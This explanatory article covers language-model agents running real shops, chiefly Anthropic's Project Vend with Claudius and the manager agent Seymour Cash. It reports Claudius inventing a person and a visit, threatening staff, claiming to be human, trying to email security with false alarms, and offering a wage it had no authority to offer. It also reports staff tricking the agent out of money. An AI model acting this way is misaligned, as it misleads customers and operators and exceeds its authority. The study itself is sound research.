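# Attempts by language-model agents to run shops, hold events and hire people in the physical world

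## How a language model can act outside the computer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, so by itself it cannot stock a refrigerator or open a café. Since 2025, researchers have connected such models to email, web browsers and payment systems, given them money, and set them tasks in the physical world, such as running a shop, gathering people in a park or getting a gym assembled. A model connected in this way and run repeatedly, so that it can act, get the result and continue, is called an agent. The agents in these trials had no robots, so people did the physical work. The company Andon Labs ran most of the business trials. Most published results come from models older than the strongest of late 2026.

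### The agent loop

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine, define an agent as a computer program that lets a language model take actions on its own to complete a task. In its simplest form the program is a loop:

1. Software sends the model a text. It contains the instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
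2. The model produces an output. Usually this is a request to use one tool, in a fixed format: the tool's name and the details, such as "set price, cola, $2.50".
3. Ordinary software reads the request and carries it out. Programmers call this a tool call.
4. The software adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model, which produces its next output.

The model does only the second step. If it writes that it will change the price but does not make the request in the right format, the price stays the same. When an output contains no tool call, Backlund and Petersson's program sends a standing message that tells the model to continue its mission using its tools. The model also does nothing between turns, so a customer's message, a delivery notice or a timer has to start the next one. Bengt, an agent that Andon Labs keeps in its own office, had a check-in every half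 hour for one of its tasks, the company's founders said in an interview on *Reality*, a 2026 episode of Latent Space's podcast.

Tools come in two broad types. Some are narrow functions that a programmer wrote for the job. Claudius, an agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude models, used tools of this type to run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on that trial, lists web search, email, note-keeping, a connection to the staff's Slack channels and a way to change prices at the checkout. The alternative is to give the model a whole computer. In the set-up that AI Digest describes in *How the AI Village works*, the model names a point on the screen to click, a server performs the click and takes a screenshot, and the screenshot goes into the next input. An agent with a mouse and a keyboard can in principle use any website that a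 person can, but it needs many more turns, since filling in one form may take a dozen clicks.

The scaffold is everything around the model (the instructions, the tools, the memory and the loop that connects them). For the Anthropic shop, Andon Labs used nearly the same scaffold as in its simulation and replaced the simulated parts. The founders recalled on Latent Space that this took about three days. They keep their scaffolds simple because they want to test the model, and a clever scaffold can hide its weaknesses. They grant that a simple scaffold may not bring out the best a model can do, and may happen to suit one model better than another for reasons nobody can see. When an agent makes a bad decision in a trial, the cause can be the model, a missing tool or poor instructions, and an outsider often can't tell which.

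### Why an agent has to keep notes

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). In most of their experiments, Backlund and Petersson gave the model the latest 30,000 tokens of the record, perhaps 20,000 English words, although the models they tested could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens. As new text came in, the oldest dropped out.

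The loop uses many tokens because the model keeps no memory between turns and has to reread the record each time. A run of at most 2,000 messages used around 25 million tokens, or more than 12,000 per message. An email to a wholesaler is far shorter than that, so most of the tokens must have come from rereading.

An agent that runs for weeks will lose access to earlier events unless it writes them down. Anthropic gave Claudius note-keeping tools to store its current balance and cash-flow projections, because the full history of the shop would have been too long for the context window. Backlund and Petersson gave their agent a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that it could search by similarity of meaning. In the AI Village, the model's input at each turn contains a basic description of its situation, then a memory text that the agent has written for itself, then the most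 recent events.

Notes solve the problem only if the agent writes down the right things and looks them up again. They also add a weakness, because the loop returns mistaken notes to the model in the same way as correct ones. A fabrication, meaning a false statement by the agent about the world or its own actions, can therefore persist in the notes. Lost text can also cause fabrications. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) attributes some false statements to customers to the correct information no longer fitting in the context window.

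### Buying, hiring and persuading

So far nothing has left the computer. In these trials agents got physical results by three routes.

Language-model agents have acted outside the computer by buying goods. An agent finds a seller and sends an order with the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge. The seller's staff and the delivery driver handle it like any other order, and need not know that a program placed it. Buying is the easiest of the three routes because much commerce is already conducted in text, but an agent can get only what somebody already sells. It also needs a means of payment, and operators have been careful about giving agents control over purchases. In Andon Labs' 2025 vending machines, the agent chose the product and a person placed the order. The company's founders told Latent Space that by 2026 the agents in the Anthropic shop could buy from Amazon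 by operating a browser.

Agents paid people to act for them. Under Claudius's instructions, Andon Labs staff would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Bengt had a wider choice of workers because it signed up on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Employment is the longest commitment, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents now hire staff for businesses they run. A worker can do things that no shop sells and can notice when an instruction makes no sense. Noticing bad instructions helps the agent, but it can make the agent's performance harder for researchers to judge, because the worker may fix mistakes without telling anyone.

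Agents have also persuaded people to volunteer. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* describes how the agents of the AI Village set out to hold an event in Dolores Park in San Francisco. A volunteer hosted it, and guests signed up through an online form. Volunteers don't need to be paid, but they have no obligation to the agent. They may come because they like the idea or because an invitation from a computer program is a novelty, and the novelty will wear off.

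### Restocking a drink

Most real tasks use more than one of these routes. Suppose the cola is running low in an office shop set up like the one Anthropic described. Claudius was told that a slot in the machine held about 10 products and the storage about 30 of each, and was warned not to order much more than that, so an order of 24 cans is reasonable.

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
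| 1 | A customer writes in the shop's chat channel that the cola is nearly gone. | Person |
| 2 | The scaffold puts the message into the model's next input, with the instructions and the recent record. | Software |
| 3 | The model writes a request to search the web for wholesalers that carry cola. | Model |
| 4 | The search tool runs the query and returns the results. | Software |
| 5 | The model writes an email that orders 24 cans for the storage address. | Model |
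| 6 | The email tool passes the order on. | Software |
| 7 | The wholesaler's staff accept the order, reply with a price and a date, and send the cans. | People |
| 8 | The model writes a note of the quantity, price and date, and the note tool saves it. | Model, then software |
| 9 | Once the cans have arrived, the model writes to Andon Labs and asks for someone to restock the shop. | Model |
| 10 | An employee of Andon Labs goes to the office and puts the cans in the refrigerator. | Person |
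| 11 | The model requests a price for the cola, and the checkout system changes it. | Model, then software |

The model acts in five of these steps, each time by writing something. No tool on Anthropic's list let Claudius look into the refrigerator, so it relied on what people and software reported. If the employee in step 10 put the cans on the wrong shelf, the model would learn of it only when somebody complained or it paid for an inspection.

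In the actual trial, one link in this chain was partly simulated. The email tool could not send real email, and Anthropic discloses that Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent, Claudius. The goods and customers were real, but Andon Labs probably answered more reliably than a wholesaler with many larger customers would have.

### Who runs the trials, and who pays

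Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded Andon Labs in 2023 under the name Vectorview, according to AI Engineer's directory entry *Andon Labs*. Axel Backlund, who had been at school with Petersson in Sweden, joined later as a co-founder, and Fröberg has since stepped down as chief executive. The start-up investor Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*, lists a team of ten in San Francisco. Andon Labs says in its safety report that it puts agents in charge of real organisations to expose safety problems before they can do widespread harm. It monitors how well the agents do the work, since broad automation could itself upset the economy, and whether they misbehave, for instance by deceiving customers or seeking power. The founders say on Latent Space that they also choose projects partly by asking what would be fun.

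Andon Labs' main customers are AI laboratories. Anthropic, an early customer, paid for tests of dangerous capabilities that Andon Labs never published. Most of the large laboratories now have one of the company's vending machines. In September 2026 the company also opened its own platform, Pion, to outsiders as a research preview. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the announcement, which presents Pion as an agent that can run any company, with access to email, phone and banking. Andon Labs therefore designs and runs the trials and writes many of the reports, while selling services to the models' makers and offering a product whose appeal depends on agents doing well. This is a reason to give extra weight to accounts by visitors, employees and journalists, although it doesn't make the company's reports false, and several of them are unflattering to the agents.

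The AI Village is a public experiment by AI Digest, a website that explains AI capabilities through demonstrations and is run as a project of Sage, an American charity. The creators, quoted in Daniel Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village*, say they gave four leading models a computer each, a shared group chat and a long-term, open-ended goal, and ran them for hours every weekday while anyone could watch online. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the models also had email, Google Docs and memory files.

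Sage wants to help the public, especially people who work on policy, understand what AI can do by showing them. It is funded by grants and donations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended $550,000 for AI Digest, and Kokotajlo, who advises the Village, gave $100,000. Joel Becker directed $71,700 to the project. In a comment on AI Digest's funding application, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, he wrote that he valued the project more as science than as communication, but that it was not yet doing the science well, because the sample was tiny and he did not know how far to trust the set-up.

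### Three questions for every case

Running a shop, holding an event in a park and hiring a handyman have little in common, and "the agent did it" can mean something very different in each case. Three questions make the cases easier to compare.

An agent's success is best judged by changes in the world, such as cans sold, guests present or equipment standing on a floor. A language model can easily produce emails, plans and announcements, and an agent's own statement that a task is complete is weak evidence because it may be fabricated. Where the result is money, costs matter as much as takings, because a shop that loses money can appear profitable if its accounts leave out the staff, the rent or the computing bill.

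The table above shows who took the physical steps for a can of cola, but an agent also needs others to take legal steps. It cannot be a party to a contract in its own right, so a person or a company has to sign the lease, hold the bank account and answer to the authorities. The founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop in San Francisco before an agent had premises to run. These people are the operators, and the agent relies partly on their reputation, credit and patience.

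Human intervention means that a person corrects, prompts, blocks or rescues the agent. The employee who fills the refrigerator in step 10 supplies labour that the agent ordered, but if the same employee sees an order for 2,400 cans and asks the agent whether it is right, that is an intervention. The two are easy to confuse because the same people often do both. Andon Labs staff could stop an outgoing email at review, and they occasionally reminded an agent that it was supposed to make a profit, as did well-meaning customers. Other language models read the agents' messages and reported suspicious ones to the staff. Published counts of interventions are probably too low, because operators record dramatic rescues but a customer's friendly hint in a chat channel may never reach a report.

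## The office shop at Anthropic in spring 2025

In a trial called Project Vend, Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025 and lost almost a quarter of its money. Andon Labs had just published Vending-Bench, its simulated vending business, and the founders wanted to try the same thing with real goods. They told Latent Space that a machine in a public place would probably attract vandals, so they asked Anthropic, already a customer, for space. Anthropic agreed because it wanted to measure how well a model could work for days or weeks without help, an ability that makes a model worth more in the economy.

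### A refrigerator, an iPad and a starting balance

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets on top and an iPad where customers checked out their own purchases. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. (Petersson recalled it on Latent Space as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic published its report ten weeks after the period it charts and is more likely to have this right.)

The excerpt Anthropic has released from the instructions describes the model as a digital agent that owns a vending machine. Its task is to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. The hourly fee for Andon Labs' help is left blank, so outsiders can't work out what labour cost the shop. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It was also free to sell things other than snacks and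 drinks.

According to Anthropic's report, Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the email tool sent no real email, but other accounts differ slightly. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that people reviewed the emails before they reached the outside world, and *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's 2026 article for the New Yorker, likewise says the messages went to Andon Labs first. Anthropic's version is the most direct and rules out any outside contact by email. If it is right, Claudius never had to persuade a real sales department to open an account for an unknown buyer. The web searches and the customers' payments were real.

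### Tungsten cubes and other requests

Backlund said on Latent Space that Andon Labs had expected Claudius to study which snacks sold best, buy more of those and test a few new ones. Andon Labs had not designed the shop for customers to order things, but Anthropic's employees did so over Slack, and Claudius got an account with the payment app Venmo so that they could pay. Much of its work therefore became finding one odd item for one person and quoting a price, which is harder to do profitably than selling cola.

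One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that a one-inch cube weighs about 300 grams. Colleagues then wanted cubes too, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items".

Claudius was good at finding things. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also acted on a good suggestion from an employee, who proposed that it collect pre-orders for unusual goods, and announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Staff tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and often made harmful requests, which it refused. Lewis-Kraus reports that they asked for methamphetamine, a very strong grain alcohol, and broadswords and flails, and that Claudius replied that medieval weapons weren't suitable for a vending machine.

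The refusals are weak evidence of skill at shopkeeping, since developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests in any setting. They do show that the agent could refuse customers, though it very seldom refused their requests about money.

Claudius gave many discount codes to people who asked for them on Slack, and let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also had a standing discount of 25% for Anthropic employees. At 25% off, a drink that costs the shop $3 needs a list price of $4 to break even. One employee asked whether the discount made sense when 99% of the customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

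Some customers lied to Claudius. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible for the trial, told CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that one of his staff had tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying Claudius had already promised a discount. According to the programme, such tricks were common in the shop's early days, but it gives no date for this one. The sum is nearly as large as the whole loss on the published chart.

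Claudius also set bad prices when nobody was pressing it. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, so it offered some at a loss. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of mandarin. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

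For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. (Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius made payments to the account, but Anthropic says it told customers to do so.) Anthropic doesn't report whether any money was lost, or how much.

### From about $1,000 to about $770

The main financial result is a line chart of what Anthropic calls the shop's net value. Sherry, in *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month* in the business magazine Inc., reads the chart as showing a fall from roughly $1,000 to around $770 over the five weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a decline after Claudius bought many metal cubes, then a brief recovery and a sharp drop. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to Claudius buying cubes and then pricing them below what it had paid.

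Lewis-Kraus adds that the shop lost 17% of its net worth on tungsten cubes in a single day in April. If Claudius had between $800 and $1,000 that morning, it lost between about $135 and $170 that day, more than half of the total loss. Most of the loss therefore came from one product rather than a steady decline. The $85 that Claudius could have made on the Irn-Bru, before delivery costs, would have covered more than a third of the total loss.

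Anthropic doesn't define the net value shown in the chart. Buying stock should not reduce net value, since the shop exchanges cash for goods of equal worth. A steep drop on a purchase suggests that Anthropic valued the cubes at their low selling price or left them out. Anthropic gives no figures for takings, number of sales or hours of paid labour. It also mentions no charge for floor space or for running the model, so the true cost of the shop was probably higher than $230.

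According to Anthropic, Claudius kept track of its stock and reordered products when they ran low. But when Lewis-Kraus visited in May, a few weeks after the chart ends, the goods on offer included Japanese cider and a bag of potatoes that had begun to rot.

### 31 March and 1 April

Halfway through the five weeks, Claudius made a different kind of false statement for about a day. On the afternoon of 31 March it referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius sent hostile replies and threatened to find another restocking service.

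Lewis-Kraus reports that after several customers complained about orders that never arrived, Claudius emailed the management of Andon Labs to report an employee for "concerning behavior" and an unprofessional tone. It said it had also phoned the company's main office to complain. Backlund replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call, since Andon Labs had no main office. Claudius then insisted it had been there in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. In Anthropic's account, it claimed to have gone there to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

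The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. According to The Decoder, it also told one employee on Slack that it was standing at the vending machine. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its tool could not send real email, but an agent with an ordinary account would have sent a security department a series of false alarms.

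Claudius worked out that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes then recorded another fabricated event, a meeting with Anthropic security at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

### What could have caused it

Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or why it ended. One possible factor it mentions is that Claudius had been told it communicated by email when it was using Slack, and had noticed the mismatch. When CBS News asked in November 2025 how the model came to describe a blazer and tie, Graham said "we just genuinely don't know".

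The instructions described Claudius as a digital agent, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. But they also gave it a name, an email address, a "home office" and a business to own, and most texts with those details are about people.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, develops that thought into a general account. A model first learns to continue all sorts of text, which requires it to learn how a wide range of characters, most of them human, write and behave. Later training strengthens one character, the helpful assistant, but the model still draws on the human ones when it writes the assistant's part. That would explain the blazer, which is one of the paper's examples, and why Claude sometimes writes "our ancestors" when discussing human evolution. It would also explain why o3, an OpenAI model, claimed in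 another group's tests to have run code on its own laptop.

This makes the content of the messages less mysterious, since a human shopkeeper visits offices, signs contracts and dresses for work. But if the tendency is always there, it can't explain why Claudius wrote this way on 31 March and apparently on no other day of the trial. The researchers also use the vending-machine case as evidence for their theory, so the theory's fit with the case doesn't independently confirm it.

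The date is another possible explanation. Models learn from a lot of text in which people play pranks on 1 April, and a model with that date in its input might produce something similar. Sarah appeared on the afternoon of 31 March, which counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because many servers keep universal time, by which 1 April began at 5 p.m. in San Francisco. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was an April Fools' joke, but it doesn't report when the date first entered the model's input.

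Whatever started the episode, the agent loop may have prolonged it, because the false claim about Sarah stayed in the record that the model reread. The imaginary security meeting may have helped end it in the same way, by giving the model a story in which Claudius was a computer program again. This is a guess, and checking it would require the notes and messages that the model was reading on those two days. Anthropic has published only a few screenshots.

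One episode in five weeks isn't enough for a useful estimate of how often such episodes happen, and Anthropic doesn't claim it is. The company does suggest that many businesses may one day run on similar models, which could then go wrong at the same time for the same reason.

### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, and gave three main reasons for the failures. Developers had trained Claude as a helpful assistant, which made it far too willing to grant requests. Claudius also lacked tools, such as better search and customer-tracking software, and had trouble learning and remembering. Anthropic suggested stronger instructions and regular reviews of the shop's results as early remedies. Later, developers might train a model specifically for business by rewarding good decisions.

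The first reason fits the discounts and gifts very well, and the people who built the shop agree with it. Petersson said on Latent Space that they had wanted an entrepreneur that, when asked to stock something, would say it might do so if five other people wanted it too. Instead, the model fetched whatever anyone asked for.

Eagerness to please can't explain why Claudius put off the Irn-Bru request, because granting it would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85. Its answer was close to the one Petersson had hoped for, but the price made it wrong in this case. A lack of tools can't explain the delay either, since the agent could search the web and had found much more obscure products. More likely, the model did not compare the offer with the cost.

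Claudius had a search tool but quoted prices for the metal cubes without using it. A better tool would not have helped unless something also made the agent search before answering. The invented Venmo account, however, may be partly due to the set-up, because Andon Labs had not planned for customers to order and pay in that way.

Claudius may have brought back the discount codes because it forgot its plan to end them, or because it remembered the plan and gave in to the next person who asked. The published record doesn't settle which. In either case, human intervention had little lasting effect. Claudius agreed with employees about the discount for only a few days, ignored their advice about the Coke Zero, and wrote to security when they told it that it had no body.

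### The forecast about middle managers

Anthropic concluded from this trial that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", though it admitted that this might seem counterintuitive. It argued that most of the failures looked fixable, through better scaffolding or general improvements in models, and that a company considering an AI manager would only need it to do about as well as a person for less money.

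The trial gives some support to the second step. A loss of $230 over five weeks is less than two days' pay for a shop assistant in San Francisco, so an agent could make many small mistakes and still be cheaper than a human manager. But Anthropic did not publish the cost of running the model or of the people who looked after it, and no human ran the same shop for comparison. It is also unclear how the losses would grow with the business, though an agent that sells below cost to anyone who asks would probably lose more money in a larger shop.

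The first step was still a prediction when Anthropic made it, since nobody had yet shown that a given change would fix a given failure. The Irn-Bru and tungsten cases suggest that some of the failures came from poor judgement, and good judgement is harder to add from outside than a customer database. Before describing the results, Anthropic had also said that failure would mean "vibe management" was not yet ready to follow "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write software from a loose description. The shop's failure doesn't contradict the forecast about what was on the horizon, but that forecast was qualified with "plausibly" and had no date, so almost any result would have been consistent with it.

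Claudius did one part of a manager's job, deciding what to order and stock while people carried out its instructions. It had unusually easy conditions, with free premises, a wholesaler that knew about the experiment and workers who wanted the trial to continue. But its customers were unusually difficult, because many were AI specialists who enjoyed tricking it. The results could therefore overstate how well an agent would handle supply in an ordinary shop and understate how well it would set prices. They provide little evidence about managing staff, because Claudius had no employees of its own to supervise.

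The forecast has proved fairly accurate. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models, better tools and compulsory price checks had largely ended the weeks in which the shop lost money, although the agents remained eager to please and still needed extensive human support. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports for Fortune that by June 2026 the project had led to AI-run stores and cafés, where agents had staff to manage.

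## The same shop with more tools and a manager agent

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the office shop open and continued to rebuild it after it lost money in spring 2025. By the end of the year it was making a small profit. Anthropic published an account of this second phase on 18 December 2025. By then Claudius had named the business "Vendings and Stuff" and was running two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London, where employees had felt left out. Anthropic had still not trained a model specifically to run a shop or added new defences against customers who tried to trick the agent.

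The main financial evidence is a chart of combined weekly profit for all the sites. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker says the shop made "a modest amount of money" over the second part of the experiment. Anthropic's written account gives no total.

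### What changed in the shop

For most of the changes, Anthropic explains the purpose but gives no separate measure of the effect.

| Change | Purpose | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5, in place of Sonnet 3.7 | A more capable model | No separate figure |
| Customer records | To keep track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | No separate figure |
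| Purchase costs always visible in the stock list | To stop Claudius selling below cost | No separate figure |
| A web browser and deeper web research | To compare suppliers, prices and delivery times | Helped the price checks "a lot" |
| Payment links | To collect the money before ordering the goods | No separate figure |
| Compulsory checks of price and delivery time | To stop Claudius guessing | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
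| A manager agent, Seymour Cash | To put pressure on Claudius to make money | Fewer discounts and gifts, but more refunds and store credit |
| A merchandise agent, Clothius | To design and order custom goods | A decent profit on many products |
| Sites in New York and London | To serve employees there | No separate figure |

Claudius also got tools for making feedback forms and setting itself reminders. It still could not pay for anything by itself, so a person reviewed each purchase before it went through. Anthropic doesn't report how often that person refused a purchase.

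On Latent Space, Backlund described another change. In the first phase, a single agent handled every conversation, so when ten Slack threads were open it had to switch between ten unfinished orders. Andon Labs split the agent into parallel branches, each with its own thread in its context window. The branches shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one Claudius.

### Seymour Cash

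Petersson said on Latent Space that Andon Labs added a second agent to counter Claudius's eagerness to please, and instructed it very firmly to put profit first. This agent, Seymour Cash, had a tool for setting targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents.

Cash wrote like a manager. In one message it congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, set out a target of $15,000 for the third quarter, required its approval for all financial decisions and banned margins under 50%. The message also put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the amount still needed to reach the target at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

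After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but there were three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals.

A refund usually costs a shop more than a discount. On a $4 drink, a 25% discount costs $1 and a full refund costs $4. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the shop had been granting 100 of these discounts and 10 refunds a month, at a cost of $100 + $40 = $140. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would be $20 + $120, which is still $140. The actual change could have saved or lost the shop money, since Anthropic gives proportions without the underlying counts, and some of the refunds were presumably for orders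 that had gone wrong. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

The large fall in discounts is a little odd, since the manager said yes eight times out of nine. Claudius may have proposed fewer discounts once it had to ask, or it may have given more refunds and credit instead. Part of the fall may have had nothing to do with Cash. Anthropic says that better instructions also reduced unwise discounts, and that customers had grown tired of haggling.

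According to Backlund, Cash would typically begin by insisting on the margin. Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would allow an exception, and after more messages the two agents would agree.

The agents sometimes talked all night without a customer or a task, because each agent's message started the other's next turn. Staff woke to find them congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence" and on a sales pipeline across four continents, though the business had sites on only two. When Andon Labs grouped all the agents' messages by meaning, one group was labelled something like "religious, existential". Anthropic had described a similar drift into spiritual language when it released the Claude 4 models. Firmer instructions eventually ended the overnight conversations.

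### Why a checklist worked better than a manager

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which Anthropic thinks is why it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Suppose Claudius wrongly gives way on 10 requests out of 100. A checker that misses one bad deal in ten would let through one of those 10 if its mistakes were unrelated to Claudius's, but all 10 if the same requests fooled it. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. The instruction to be strict should have moved Cash towards the better case, but judging by the approval figures, it doesn't seem to have moved Cash very far, although nobody has published how many of the 800 or so approvals were mistakes.

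Petersson also guessed that both agents drifted back towards being the helpful assistants they were trained to be, whatever their instructions said. He thought this happened because, as they talked for hours, their context windows filled with their own messages and held less information from the outside world. If he is right, a manager agent would do better with short exchanges and fresh information than with a long discussion. Andon Labs has not explored this much, and Backlund said it was still on his list.

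The compulsory checks gave Claudius outside information before it made a customer an offer. In the first phase, it had quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost. Now, when a customer asked for a new product, its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time first, so the supplier's price was already in the model's context when it wrote its quote. Claudius had no influence over a wholesaler's listed price, whereas it could persuade Cash to make an exception by describing a customer's troubles.

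Anthropic ranks these checks among its most effective changes and says it rediscovered that bureaucracy matters, because procedures give an organisation a memory of past mistakes. Procedures may matter even more for agents than for people. In spring 2025 Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. A rule in the standing instructions doesn't depend on the agent remembering its own decision, because the scaffold sends the instructions again at every turn. Anthropic writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it only instructed Claudius to follow them, so Claudius could presumably still have skipped a step.

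The merchandise agent, Clothius, worked better than the manager. It had tools for placing an image on a product and ordering the result. It took over the T-shirts, hats and socks that employees kept requesting, which left Claudius to sell food and drink. The best-selling custom product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball, which had a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder's reading of the sales chart. Hats with the shop's name sold at a loss of about 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Some types of tungsten cube became profitable, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could put logos on them itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's accounts include the cost of the engraver.

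Clothius could be useful without better judgment than Claudius because it did different work. Andon Labs' agents later divided their work in a similar way. By spring 2026 they were running on a newer Sonnet model, and Backlund said Cash now handled new projects, such as a mystery box it planned to sell, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. Claudius had also become less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it had less need for a strict manager.

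The division of work wasn't perfect. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and read the message only after finishing, so its cheerful report of the purchase appeared directly below the instruction not to make it. Cash replied that this was the third time and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. Human colleagues could easily make the same mistake, but an agent that reads new messages only between steps is especially prone to it.

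### Onions, a security guard and an election

Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who simply wanted to buy something, but it still made mistakes with unusual proposals, as did Cash.

A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash enthusiastically endorsed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the price had risen above $0.65, and the engineer would pay the shop if it had fallen below that. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

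The contract would have been poor business even if it had been legal. Cash had chosen $0.65, the middle of a supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. At the top of that range the shop would have owed $60, and at the bottom it would have received $60. The terms included no fee, so the shop would have taken on somebody else's risk without being paid for it. Cash had researched wholesale prices, as a good procedure would require, but the research didn't address whether the shop should make such a bet.

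In another case, an employee reported seeing several people take things from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then tried to recruit the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius did not mention that the CEO would have to approve the hire until a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire anyone. The manager did not prevent the offer because Claudius had started negotiating pay without consulting it.

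Before Cash became manager, Andon Labs asked Claudius to let employees vote on the new manager's name. Petersson recalled on Latent Space that one employee wanted "Jimmy Apples" and persuaded Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had delivered the votes of Apple's entire workforce. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for the name.

An employee called Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg". According to Anthropic, a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive. Accounts differ on how this happened and how it ended. Petersson remembered the winner arguing for himself, getting friends to vote for him and resigning the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control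 and give it to Cash. Either way, Claudius had accepted vote totals on somebody's word, and an ordinary online poll would have counted the votes correctly.

People got the agents out of all three situations. Anthropic counts these rescues, delivering goods and stacking shelves as human support that the agents still needed. As in the first phase, it attributes much of the trouble to the models' training to be helpful. That explanation fits the refunds well but the election less well, since Claudius could have counted the votes properly and been just as friendly.

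### Too many changes at once

The shop clearly did better in late 2025 than in the spring, but nobody can attribute the gain to one cause because the models, tools, instructions and customers' behaviour all changed over the same months. Anthropic says it kept adjusting the set-up throughout, with no clean break between the two phases. It reports no period in which the old model used the new tools or the new model used the old ones.

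Cash had started the job by the end of September at the latest, since it sent a message about the third-quarter target, but the unbroken run of profitable weeks began only in October. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the timing is consistent with a large effect from the newer model. It is also consistent with several other explanations, including the improvements Anthropic was still making to the instructions.

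The customers had also changed. By late 2025 Anthropic's staff had largely stopped pressing Claudius for bargains, though some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price or getting Claudius to end every message with a certain emoji. A shop with gentler customers will lose less money even if the shopkeeper hasn't improved. Anthropic noticed that its staff were testing Claudius less and handed it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters were still interested in testing it.

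Growth may also help explain why the loss-making weeks disappeared. A $150 loss on tungsten cubes turns a week with $100 of other profit into a loss. If several sites together earn $400 in other profit that week, the same mistake still leaves a profit of $250. Claudius could therefore still have been making some expensive mistakes, as the branded hats suggest.

### Claims and figures from 2026

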